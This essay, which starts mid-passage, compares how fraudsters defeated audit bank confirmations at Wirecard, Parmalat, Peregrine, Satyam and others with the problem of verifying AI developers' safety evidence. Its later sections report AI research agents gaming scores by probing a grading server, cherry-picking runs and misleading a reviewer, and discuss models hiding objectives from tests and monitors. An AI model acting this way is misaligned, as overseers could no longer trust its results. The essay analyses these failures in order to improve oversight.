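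Wirecard replied that the 34 names were only labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants, and that it had kept old labels after the original customer left. KPMG could have checked this with a list matching labels to merchants for 2016 to 2018. It asked for one, but Wirecard did not produce it. Wirecard did produce lists for 2019 containing 33 companies, 32 of which KPMG found in company registers.

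That result is weaker than it looks, because a register entry shows that a company exists but not that it ever sent a payment through Wirecard's partner. The reporters had at least asked the companies, and only the companies could confirm the payments.

### Two banks in Manila

KPMG began work on October 31, 2019. Wirecard told KPMG that in the same quarter Citadelle gave up the trusteeship and recommended a successor, a law firm in Asia. The successor took over in November or December, and the balances moved to accounts in its name at two new banks in Manila, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. Wirecard's management board approved the change of trustee afterward, in a resolution dated February 20, 2020, and KPMG again saw no sign that anyone had vetted the firm.

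On February 19 and March 5, 2020, KPMG received electronic copies of statements for four accounts, two at each bank. Each account had opened in December with a deposit of 1,000 euros and received a second payment on December 16. KPMG blacked out the amounts of the second payments in its published report. The statements did not mention Wirecard. They also did not show where the money had come from, so they could not have linked it to the partners' business even if they were genuine.

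KPMG's investigators then went to Manila, where an employee at a branch of one of the banks told them on March 4 that the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. The same day, Wirecard's management board signed a representation letter about the escrow accounts. EY then had what looked like much better evidence in letters from the two banks, dated March 16 and 17 and addressed to EY, which named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners of the money.

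EY sent KPMG scans of these letters, and KPMG noticed that for both accounts at one of the banks, the confirmed balance was exactly 1,000 euros lower than the balance on the statement. KPMG was told that the opening deposit belonged to the trustee and that the letters counted only Wirecard's share. This explanation was plausible, and the discrepancy may have made the letters more convincing, since one might expect a forger to make the numbers match.

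Even so, KPMG did not accept the letters as proof. It wanted each bank to reply to it directly, from the neutral department that normally handled such inquiries rather than from a branch. Those replies had not arrived when KPMG finished its report, and the reason given was the spread of the coronavirus. KPMG wrote that it could not yet judge how reliable the letters to EY were.

### Forged papers and 200 million records

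Most of the other documents KPMG received were electronic copies, so it could not examine the originals. At least some were forgeries. *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (amediadragon, 2022), a reposted newspaper report, describes one set. In 2018 Wirecard had received 50 million euros, purportedly from one of the Asian escrow accounts. When KPMG examined the payment, Wirecard's chief accountant forged papers about it, which went to both KPMG and EY. He later admitted the forgery but denied any part in the wider fraud.

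The payment proved only that someone had 50 million euros to send, though an auditor who saw real money arrive might well have concluded that the escrow account existed. To learn more, KPMG needed to trace the payment to its source.

On April 15, 2020, Wirecard also gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, which it said came from its own new processing platform. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements for that month and found differences of no more than 0.017%. It saw nothing at that stage to make it seriously doubt that the data were authentic. But the records came from Wirecard and the statements from its partners, and if the same people had prepared both, they would be expected to match closely. Asking merchants to confirm their transactions would have been a much harder test to pass. KPMG planned to do this with a selection of them, including a random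 sample, but had not done so when it reported.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It blamed weaknesses in Wirecard's organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate.

On April 28, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence for the allegation of balance sheet forgery. NZ Herald reported that the chief executive, Markus Braun, told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances". On May 3, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the partner revenues as verified by the standards of an ordinary annual audit. It cited, among other documents, the balance confirmations from partners and trustees, which KPMG had just called insufficient for its purposes.

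### How it ended

EY still had to decide whether to approve the 2019 accounts, in which the escrow money had grown to 1.9 billion euros. As a test, it asked Wirecard to transfer 440 million euros, in several payments, from the Manila accounts to Germany, but the money never arrived.

A test transfer has an advantage over a letter, because a forger can confirm 400 million euros as easily as 4 million but can't send 400 million without having it. But Wirecard had managed to produce 50 million euros in 2018, so a small transfer might have made EY more confident without giving it much evidence.

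EY also asked the banks themselves, not just their branches, and on June 16, 2020, both said that the documents in their names were fake. Two days later, Wirecard announced that EY could not find enough evidence for the 1.9 billion, about a quarter of the balance sheet. The banks said publicly that Wirecard was not a client, and the Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Each bank also found signs that one of its junior employees had helped produce a false document.

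According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22 that the 1.9 billion euros was missing. By then the company thought the money had probably never existed. It filed for insolvency on June 25.

### What courts and regulators have decided since

In May 2022, a Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void in a case brought by the insolvency administrator. The court did not have to decide whether particular confirmations were forged, because accounts that report assets the company doesn't have are wrong whatever caused the error.

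In 2025 a Singapore court convicted Citadelle's director of falsifying letters about the escrow balances, and a British businessman of instigating some of the falsifications. Both received prison sentences. So at least some of the letters really came from the trustee, but its statements in them were false.

The criminal trial of Braun and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a news agency report of December 3, 2026, the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, though further delays are possible. Prosecutors allege that the defendants inflated the accounts for years with invented revenue, causing 3 billion euros in damage. One defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. The former chief accountant denies complicity. Braun says that he knew nothing, that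 the partner business was real, and that the proceeds were diverted by a group around Jan Marsalek, a former board member who disappeared in 2020.

The judges have made it fairly clear that they don't believe Braun. In September 2026, the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive investigation had found no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had diverted money from it, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. He made these remarks during the trial, before any judgment. If the verdict follows them, KPMG's 200 million records described transactions that never took place.

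The German audit regulator, APAS, found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm 500,000 euros and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. A judgment reprinted in WPK Magazin (2026), the journal of the German chamber of auditors, also reports the opinion of an auditor appointed by the authorities as a special investigator. He could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts an unqualified opinion, and he spoke of "serious failings". The judgment records this as his view, not as a finding of the court.

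That case was about whether the insolvency administrator could see EY's working files. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided in *Auskunfts- und Einsichtsrechte des Insolvenzverwalters gegenüber Wirtschaftsprüfern* (2025) that an audit contract is legally a contract to manage a client's affairs, which carries duties of disclosure under German law.

No court has yet settled whether EY must compensate investors. Thousands of them had hoped for an answer from a model case, a procedure in which one court decides the questions that many lawsuits have in common. In BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), Bavaria's highest court held that claims against an auditor over a statutory audit did not belong in such a case under the version of the model-case law valid until July 19, 2024. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2026. The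 investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now resume the individual lawsuits that courts had suspended, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The Federal Court had already ruled in favor of a bank that had lent to Wirecard, holding that the lower courts should not have suspended its suit against the auditor, as the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) explains. These rulings are about procedure, so they are not evidence for or against EY's audit work.

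### Did the auditors skip the rule, or did the fraud beat it?

The case can be read as a failure to apply the rule about external confirmation, rather than a failure of the rule itself. The money was supposedly at OCBC, so EY should have asked OCBC to confirm it, but EY relied on the trustee instead. This explains nearly everything about the audits of 2016 to 2018. Because EY did not ask the bank, the fraud did not need an accomplice at OCBC, a fake website or an intercepted letter.

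The weak point in EY's confirmations was the choice of respondent. A trustee knows what it holds, and in an honest arrangement its word is useful evidence, but Wirecard's managers chose this one. The bank had a record of the account that neither the managers nor the trustee controlled. EY also accepted papers that had passed through Wirecard. That made things worse, but it can't have been decisive if the trustee was lying, because Citadelle's director could have sent the same false figures straight to EY.

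EY might argue, probably correctly, that OCBC would have needed the trustee's permission to reply because its customer was the trustee, not Wirecard. But an honest trustee could have given permission in one sentence, and a refusal would have been a strong warning.

EY itself gave a different explanation. When Wirecard collapsed, EY said that several parties around the world had carried out an elaborate fraud, using false documents made to deceive auditors, and that even very thorough procedures may not uncover collusion on that scale. On this account, a determined fraudster who expects the auditor to write to a bank will arrange for someone at the bank to reply.

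This fits the events of early 2020 much better than those of the earlier years. The letters of March 16 and 17 had the right form. They were in writing, from banks, and addressed to the auditor. A real employee at a real branch also gave the expected answer in person. An auditor using a checklist would have ticked most of the boxes. The timing also suggests that someone was preparing for direct questions. Just as KPMG started asking, the money "moved" from a bank that would have denied holding it to two banks where false answers were available. No court has made this inference.

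But confirmation can work even against such people, as the Manila episode shows. KPMG saw the same letters as EY and declined to rely on them, because it wanted an answer from a department that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had chosen. Under the existing rules, auditors were already supposed to ask someone who knows and to check where a reply comes from. The deception collapsed in June, when the same question was put to the banks instead of to people at their branches. The bank letters had held up for three months, while the trustee's letters had worked for at least three annual audits.

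A letter to OCBC in early 2017 would have had a good chance of ending the fraud, although the people behind it might have moved the money to Manila three years sooner. Either way, they would have had to recruit bank staff, which is riskier than asking a friendly trustee for another letter.

Neither explanation accounts for how much paper there was. EY and KPMG had confirmations from three partners and a trustee, as well as contracts, statements, minutes and screenshots, all of which agreed. Suppose that three of these documents were each five times more likely to exist if the business was real than if it was not. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds that it was real by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. If one group of people could produce all three, the second and third would follow almost automatically from the first, and the odds would rise only about fivefold. A single deception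 can therefore make several apparently separate confirmations wrong at once. KPMG saw part of the problem when it objected that the papers covered only Wirecard's dealings with its partners and not the whole chain of transactions. It could have got around the problem by contacting a random sample of merchants, provided that it found their addresses itself.

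## How have other companies faked or defeated confirmations?

Wirecard's false confirmations came first from a trustee that its managers had chosen, and later from bank branches in Manila. Other companies have used different, often simpler methods. They have forged the bank's reply, intercepted the auditor's letter, carried the letters themselves, or obtained false answers from a real bank. Even an accurate answer from a bank can mislead an auditor who should have asked a different question.

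### Parmalat and the Bank of America letter

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, reported that at the end of 2002 its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held 3.95 billion euros in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. Neither the account nor the assets existed, according to the SEC's complaint against Parmalat. Bonlat's auditor, the Italian firm of Grant Thornton, had certified its financial statements based on a forged confirmation.

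In the Parmalat scandal, someone forged a bank's reply to an auditor's confirmation request. The letter, dated March 6, 2003, was on the bank's stationery and listed three accounts, the largest holding $3.54 billion in securities. It carried the signature of a real employee in the New York office that should have received the request. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reported that she denied signing the letter and that the bank said no request had ever arrived. The auditor, Grant Thornton, had apparently prepared one, but it was unclear whether the firm had mailed it or had let a Parmalat subsidiary do so. If the subsidiary had the request, forging a reply was easy, because nobody at the bank knew that an auditor was waiting for an answer.

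Calling the employee through the bank's main number would probably have exposed the letter. There was reason to call, because investors had been asking since 2001 why a company with so much cash kept borrowing.

Grant Thornton's Italian firm may have been complicit rather than careless. Italian law obliged Parmalat to change auditors in 1999, and Deloitte took over the group, but Grant Thornton kept auditing Bonlat. *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2009), a US court opinion, summarises the investors' allegation that insiders at Parmalat and at Grant Thornton's Italian firm moved the fictitious deals to Bonlat to hide them from the new auditor. The opinion did not decide whether this was true, and Grant Thornton said Parmalat had duped it. If the investors were right, no improvement in the confirmation letters would have helped, because the auditor was part of the fraud.

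Parmalat collapsed when it ran out of money. In November 2003 its auditor refused to sign the half-year accounts, partly because nobody could verify 500 million euros in a Cayman Islands hedge fund, and in December the company missed a bond payment of 150 million euros. Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, writes that Grant Thornton then asked Bank of America about the account under pressure from the Italian securities regulator. Storelli dates the bank's three-line faxed reply to December 9, but Parmalat dated it to December 17, the same day as the auditor's request, according to CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*. On either date, the bank's real reply came nine months after the forged one.

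### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, had to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Peregrine Financial Group, Inc* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois compared the broker's records for one such account with the real balance. In February 2010 the records showed about $207 million, but the account held less than $10 million. By July 2012 the records showed $225 million and the account held about $5 million. Russell Wasendorf, the owner, controlled the account and admitted to misappropriating customers' money since the early 1990s.

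Peregrine's auditor, a sole practitioner named Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, posted the confirmation request herself. But the CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator, found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare it, choose the recipient and hand her the envelope, and barred her from practising before it. She believed the form was going to a bank, but the address was a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He confirmed the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and sent the form back to her.

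The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that supervised Peregrine, made much the same mistake. Its president told the US Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012) that in 2010 and 2011 the NFA had mailed its requests to a post office box given in a letter that purportedly came from the bank. The letter was forged, but the address did not look odd because banks often use such boxes to manage their paperwork. Wasendorf wrote the replies to both the auditor and the NFA, so their confirmations of the money only appeared to be separate.

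The NFA may have received the true figure more than a year before the fraud ended. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the NFA contacted U.S. Bank in early 2011 and got a response showing less than $10 million. A few days later, a fax supposedly from the bank showed more than $200 million. The Journal relied on an unnamed source, and Roth's testimony does not mention the episode. If it happened, the NFA should have called the bank to find out which figure was real.

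The prospect of electronic confirmation ended the fraud at Peregrine. In June 2012 the NFA told the firm that it was moving to electronic confirmation, which would send the question to the bank through a website instead of to an address on a letter. Peregrine had to authorise the change, and Wasendorf did so on July 8, a week after receiving the form. He attempted suicide the next day, leaving a confession. The NFA learned the real balance by phone rather than through the new system. It sent Peregrine's staff to the bank and had the manager join a conference call. The manager said that the balance was about 5 million dollars and that the balances confirmed in 2010 and 2011 had been inflated too.

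Wasendorf received a 50-year prison sentence.

### Satyam's managers carried the letters

Two Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network audited Satyam Computer Services, an Indian IT company. They relied on Satyam's management to send the confirmation requests to the banks and bring back the replies. The PCAOB (2011) found that this violated its standard and the firms' own audit plan. Management used false confirmations to help hide an overstatement of about $1 billion in cash. According to an article reposted by TaxGuru, the company later said it had held $66 million at the end of September 2008.

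The auditors therefore treated forwarded letters as if they were direct replies. The SEC described the failures as a sign of poor quality control throughout PW India, the firms' group, and found that its audit teams routinely gave up control of confirmations. A reviewer from the same group would have seen nothing unusual in the Satyam file.

PW India replied that neither US order had found intentional wrongdoing by its staff, according to Governance Now's *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India* (2011). This is a fair defence against a charge of fraud, but by letting management handle the letters, even honest auditors gave Satyam what it could have got from corrupt ones. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid the two US regulators 7.5 million dollars. The PCAOB also required an independent monitor. In India, a tribunal later quashed the securities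 regulator's two-year audit ban on Price Waterhouse, partly for lack of jurisdiction, according to The Hans India's *PwC-Satyam case*.

No audit procedure exposed Satyam. Its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed in January 2009.

### Longtop and the banks that answered falsely

Two years later, Deloitte received false bank confirmations for Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company whose shares traded in New York. Deloitte's Shanghai firm had audited Longtop since at least 2007 and obtained the confirmations directly from the banks, according to a column quoted by China Digital Times. Satyam's auditors had failed to do this.

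While auditing the year to March 2011, Deloitte visited some of the banks. Staff there had no record of certain transactions and said that earlier replies were false, according to extracts from Deloitte's resignation letter in The ExP Group's *Is it acceptable for a client to hold your audit files hostage?*. Deposit figures were wrong and significant loans were missing, as CA NeWs Beta's *Auditors in China burned by cash balance scandals* (2011) also reported.

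On May 17 Deloitte began a second round of confirmations. RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011) infers that Deloitte asked the banks' headquarters this time, instead of the branches that had answered before. Within hours, Longtop officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped the confirmations. They told the banks that Deloitte was not Longtop's auditor, seized documents and threatened to keep Deloitte's staff on the premises unless they left their files behind. Deloitte resigned on May 22 and warned that investors could no longer rely on its earlier audit reports.

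The full resignation letter, which Going Concern republished, also describes a call in which Longtop's chairman told a Deloitte partner that fake revenue in earlier years had left fake cash on the books. The chairman did not answer when the partner asked how much, so the letter gives no total.

It also leaves open who wrote the false replies. Collusion by branch employees is the natural explanation, since the letters apparently came straight from the banks and the company panicked when Deloitte asked again. But someone outside the banks could also have intercepted the earlier requests, as Wasendorf did. Either way, the panic was strong evidence for Deloitte, because a company whose money is in the bank has very little reason to threaten its auditors over a letter that would prove it.

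Deloitte did not explain why it had gone back to the banks. Shortly before, it had resigned as auditor of another Chinese company, China MediaExpress, partly because of questions about bank confirmations. More than two dozen China-based companies had also disclosed auditor resignations or accounting problems since March. Deloitte therefore had good reason to distrust bank replies that showed no problems at Longtop.

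### Kangde Xin's pooled account

Kangde Xin, a Chinese maker of plastic films, failed to repay about 1 billion yuan of bonds in January 2019, even though it had reported about 15 billion yuan in cash. It said 12.2 billion of this was at a Bank of Beijing branch.

Kangde Xin's account was part of a cash pool, in which the bank sweeps the money of several companies in a group into one account, usually the parent's, and records how much each company has paid in. The parent can then spend the money or lend it to other companies in the group. Kangde Xin's account could therefore show 12.2 billion yuan after the parent had taken all of it. China's securities regulator later found that the actual balance was zero.

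The bank's reply to the auditor reportedly gave the figure as 12.2 billion and mentioned a linked account that had swept up the same amount. The honesty of this answer is debatable. Every word may have been true, but a bank that runs a cash pool should know that an auditor will read "balance" as money the company has. The auditor needed to ask how much Kangde Xin could withdraw the next day and who else could draw on the money. It declined to give an opinion on the 2018 accounts, but by then the missed bond payment had already made the cash look doubtful.

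### What the remedies fix

The frauds at Parmalat and Kangde Xin came to light when the companies ran out of money, and a confession exposed the one at Satyam. Attempts at confirmation exposed only the frauds at Peregrine and Longtop, and in both cases the verifier had stopped repeating the previous year's procedure. At Peregrine, another letter to Wasendorf's post office box would have produced another forged reply.

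The NFA changed its methods quickly after Peregrine. The Des Moines Register's *Regulator* (2012) reports that the NFA checked the addresses of all banks holding customers' money with the banks themselves, and that by early August 2012 it had completed 80% of a review of 25 similar firms without finding a comparable discrepancy. The review covered bank accounts but not other places a broker might keep customers' money, such as money market accounts. The National Futures Association (2013) later accepted 21 recommendations from outside consultants, including training its auditors to be more sceptical.

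The auditor could have defeated Wasendorf's scheme by finding the bank's address independently, which takes little effort. A confirmation platform does this work for many auditors at once by checking each bank's identity when it joins. The auditor then selects the bank, the audited company gives permission, and a bank employee answers through the platform. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) described one platform company, Confirmation.com, as having almost no competition.

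A platform makes it much harder to forge or intercept a reply, but the bank employee who answers can still lie or be careless. In the earlier example with three separate risks of 2%, a perfect platform would remove only the risk of someone interfering with the messages, so the chance of a false confirmation would fall from about 6% to about 4%. It may fall by less if people who can no longer forge a letter start bribing bank staff instead.

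If a confirmation platform accepts an impostor as a bank, every auditor who selects that "bank" will write to the impostor, and their confirmations will all fail for the same reason. This is one reason the US rule requires auditors to examine the controls of such services. Asking for the company's permission is also a risk, because it gives a dishonest manager advance notice. Wasendorf had a week's notice, although he did not manage to use it.

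Roth also proposed giving regulators view-only access to brokers' bank accounts, so they could check a balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank. Later, banks would report balances every day and a program would compare them with the brokers' figures. But the regulator must log in itself, because Wasendorf also forged printouts of the bank's online balance reports. And a regulator looking at a pooled account might see the same misleading balance as Kangde Xin's auditor.

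An auditor can guard against dishonest branch staff by writing to the bank's head office, as Deloitte apparently did. The branch then no longer controls the answer, though the head office may still rely on what the branch entered in the bank's system.

| Failure | Case and amount | What exposed it | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reply | Parmalat, €3.95 billion | Cash crisis, then a new request to the bank | Check the reply with the bank, or use a platform | An auditor who is part of the fraud |
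| False respondent | Peregrine, over $215 million | Switch to electronic confirmation | Find the address independently, or use a platform | An impostor registered on the platform |
| Surrendered channel | Satyam, about $1 billion | Chairman's confession | Auditor sends every request and receives every reply | Audit firms that ignore the rule |
| Colluding respondent (probable) | Longtop, total unknown | Bank visits and a second round of requests | Ask the head office | Collusion there, or false entries in the bank's records |
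| Wrong or narrow question | Kangde Xin, 12.2 billion yuan | Missed bond payment | Ask what the company can withdraw, and about linked accounts and debts | Arrangements the auditor didn't think to ask about |

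## Who outside an AI developer could know whether its safety evidence is true?

In each of these frauds, someone outside the company had records that could have shown the truth. Someone verifying evidence about an AI model first has to find out whether anyone outside the developer has such records.

An outsider may also have to check both the developer and the AI system that ran the tests and wrote up the results. That system may have tested a copy of itself or the model that will replace it.

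### AI systems as auditors and researchers

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three AI agents that do parts of an alignment audit. The first played an auditing game, a format that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers train a model to have a secret goal, and an auditor who doesn't know the goal tries to find it. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The second agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a human had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

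Bank confirmations lack detection rates like these. But the researchers acknowledge that planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and they had also used the hidden-goal game while developing their agent. A commenter on the post noted that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and code written to pass known tests. Either behavior would be a serious defect in an AI system that produces safety evidence. The commenter also asked whether a misaligned agent would report misalignment in a copy of itself or a successor.

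AI systems also do more open-ended alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

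They also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although the task was to train a model to judge it. They repeated training runs with different random starting numbers and kept the run that happened to score best.

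The fourth trick is the most interesting for an auditor. The researchers had moved the correct answers from the agents' workspace to a separate server, which returned only a score. An agent could change its answer to a single question, submit everything again, and see whether the score went up. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. The scores were accurate and nobody tampered with the server's messages, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could work out the answers from the scores.

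The best method also worked on two new sets of problems, so cheating doesn't fully explain the main result. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. A safety report that gave only the 0.97 would lead readers to greatly overestimate what the agents had found.

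### One model in several roles

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

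The researchers took good precautions against cheating. The agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know that each kind of behaviour had one further benchmark. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. The top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the score on the secret benchmark, which is good evidence that the improvement was real.

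However, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods in this study, reviewed the code before each run, and afterwards decided which suspicious records showed cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

The 2.4% therefore includes only the cheating by Opus 4.8 that Opus 4.8, as the monitor, detected. In its summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Anthropic adds that this may not be true of future models. An auditor would want to know how often the monitor misses cheating, which can't be determined from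 the count of 39.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The scores came from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations and checks for misbehaviour. In the experiments on small models, the researchers had held Petri back as a final test. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than it looks.

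Routine work can also give a model access to the software that produces evidence about it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, points to a case in which Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such debugging to influence its own measurements. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 did so.

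An outsider who wants to rely on this evidence needs to know whether the AI system did what it reported and whether the company passed on everything. The developer's own staff can help check the AI system's report, as Chen and colleagues did by hiding a benchmark from their agents, but they can't vouch that their employer passed on everything.

The evidence can also mislead when neither party is dishonest. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could convince a developer that a badly misaligned model is safe even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The version of the argument posted online explains that research agents often share weights and training data, and that their results share assumptions, so many results may err in the same direction. A developer who treats these results as independent will be too confident,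 even if no single piece of evidence is wrong.

### A deposit has two sides

A bank deposit is an asset for the company and a debt for the bank. The bank therefore has its own reason to keep an accurate record, because it would lose money if it recorded too large a balance.

Nobody outside an AI developer owes or stores a model's goals, as a bank owes a company its deposits, so nobody outside has a reason to keep a record of them. The developer has no such record either. It has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, but it can't look up a goal in them as a bank looks up an account. It has to infer the goals from the model's behavior and from a partial understanding of how the model works inside.

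At least some of the people behind Wirecard's false letters presumably knew that the money wasn't there. With a misaligned model, though, there may be no human who knows whether the safety evidence is true. Confirmation can't help in that case, because it only passes on what somebody already knows.

The difference matters less for other claims in a safety report. Developers rent computers, sell access to their models and hire people to help with tests, so outsiders have some evidence of these activities.

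| Claim | Who could confirm it | Basis for the answer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used a stated amount of computation | Cloud companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers | Usage records, bills, deliveries | Computation the developer got elsewhere |
| The released model is the one that was tested | Cloud companies that host it; to some extent, customers | The files the host runs; customers' own use | A host that never examines the files; customers who can't tell similar versions apart |
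| The developer ran a test as described | Contractors who took part; an outside service that keeps the logs | What they saw or recorded | Runs they never knew about |
| The model scored a stated result on a test | Anyone with the test and access to the model | Their own rerun | A bad test, or a model that recognises it |
| The model has no hidden objective | Nobody, from existing records | None | The claim itself |

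A cloud company is the closest equivalent to a bank. It charges for the use of its chips, so it has to keep its own records of that use. But it has no records of chips that the developer owns or rents from somebody else, just as a bank can't report a company's loans from other banks. It also may not be fully independent. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

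It also matters which version of a model the developer tested. The early version of Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 worked on had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and it behaved considerably worse than the released one. A test result for "Opus 4.8" is of little use to readers who don't know which version it describes. Customers might notice a large difference in behaviour, but somebody has to compare the files, perhaps with the help of attestation, to establish that the tested and released models are the same.

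The most useful fact about how a test was conducted may be how many times somebody ran it. For each kind of behaviour, the best result in the August study was the highest of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues warn that picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the result look better than it is. In the weak-to-strong experiment, anybody with the server's log could have seen the agents repeatedly submitting nearly identical answers. Such a log would be internal evidence if the developer kept it, but an outside service could run the server. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to have access to staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power, among other things.

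A model's measured behaviour is in one respect easier to check than a bank balance, because the verifier doesn't have to take anybody's word for it. An evaluator with access to the model, such as the research organisation METR, can rerun the test and compare the scores. If the developer or its AI system made up the result, the rerun will probably show it.

### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu address the last row of the table in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026). They argue that no amount of behavioural testing can establish that a model has no hidden objective.

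Their first premise is that a behavioural test records only what the model outputs during the test. The second is that a model with a hidden objective could suppress the relevant behaviour while being tested, and so leave the same record as a model that never had the objective. Nobody could then tell from the record which of the two the developer has. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, had the same worry while reading a system card: if the model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?"

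A calculation with invented figures, like the earlier one about bank balances, shows how much this weakens the evidence from a test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and 50 of those hide it in every test. A good test catches 45 of the other 50, and all 900 models without a hidden objective pass. Of the 955 models that pass, 900 have no hidden objective, so a pass raises the probability that a model has none from 90% to about 94.2%. Catching the remaining five would raise it only to about 94.7%, because the 50 that hide their objective in every test would still pass. If only 10 models did so, a test that caught the other 90 would raise it to about 98.9%.

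Seth and Sankarapu still consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has some ability, or to put bounds on its bias. The tests can also catch misaligned models that don't hide their misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three and cleared two harmless models. This is encouraging, though five models is a small sample and the result doesn't cover models that hide.

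Incidents of misbehaviour can also be informative. Anthropic attributed its higher rating of alignment risk in August 2026 to uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. An outsider harmed by a model can confirm that the harm happened, but millions of customers who have had no trouble can't confirm that the model has no hidden objective. Their experience is still some evidence against one, because a model that behaves well only in tests should sooner or later misbehave in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence if the model is waiting for a rare opportunity that no customer has given it.

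One objection Seth and Sankarapu discuss is that aviation and medical device regulators rely on tests and safety cases, which give them useful estimates of risk without certainty. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these products have to work. Nobody can yet say the same about the most capable AI models. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also behave differently when it is being inspected.

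Another objection is that a developer can use AI control, which means keeping a model's actions within safe limits whatever its goals are, for instance by monitoring it and restricting what it can do. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this reduces risk, but point out that it addresses a different question, since it depends on the safeguards holding. This may make outside confirmation easier, because an outsider can test a safeguard by trying to get past it but has no way to look up a model's goals.

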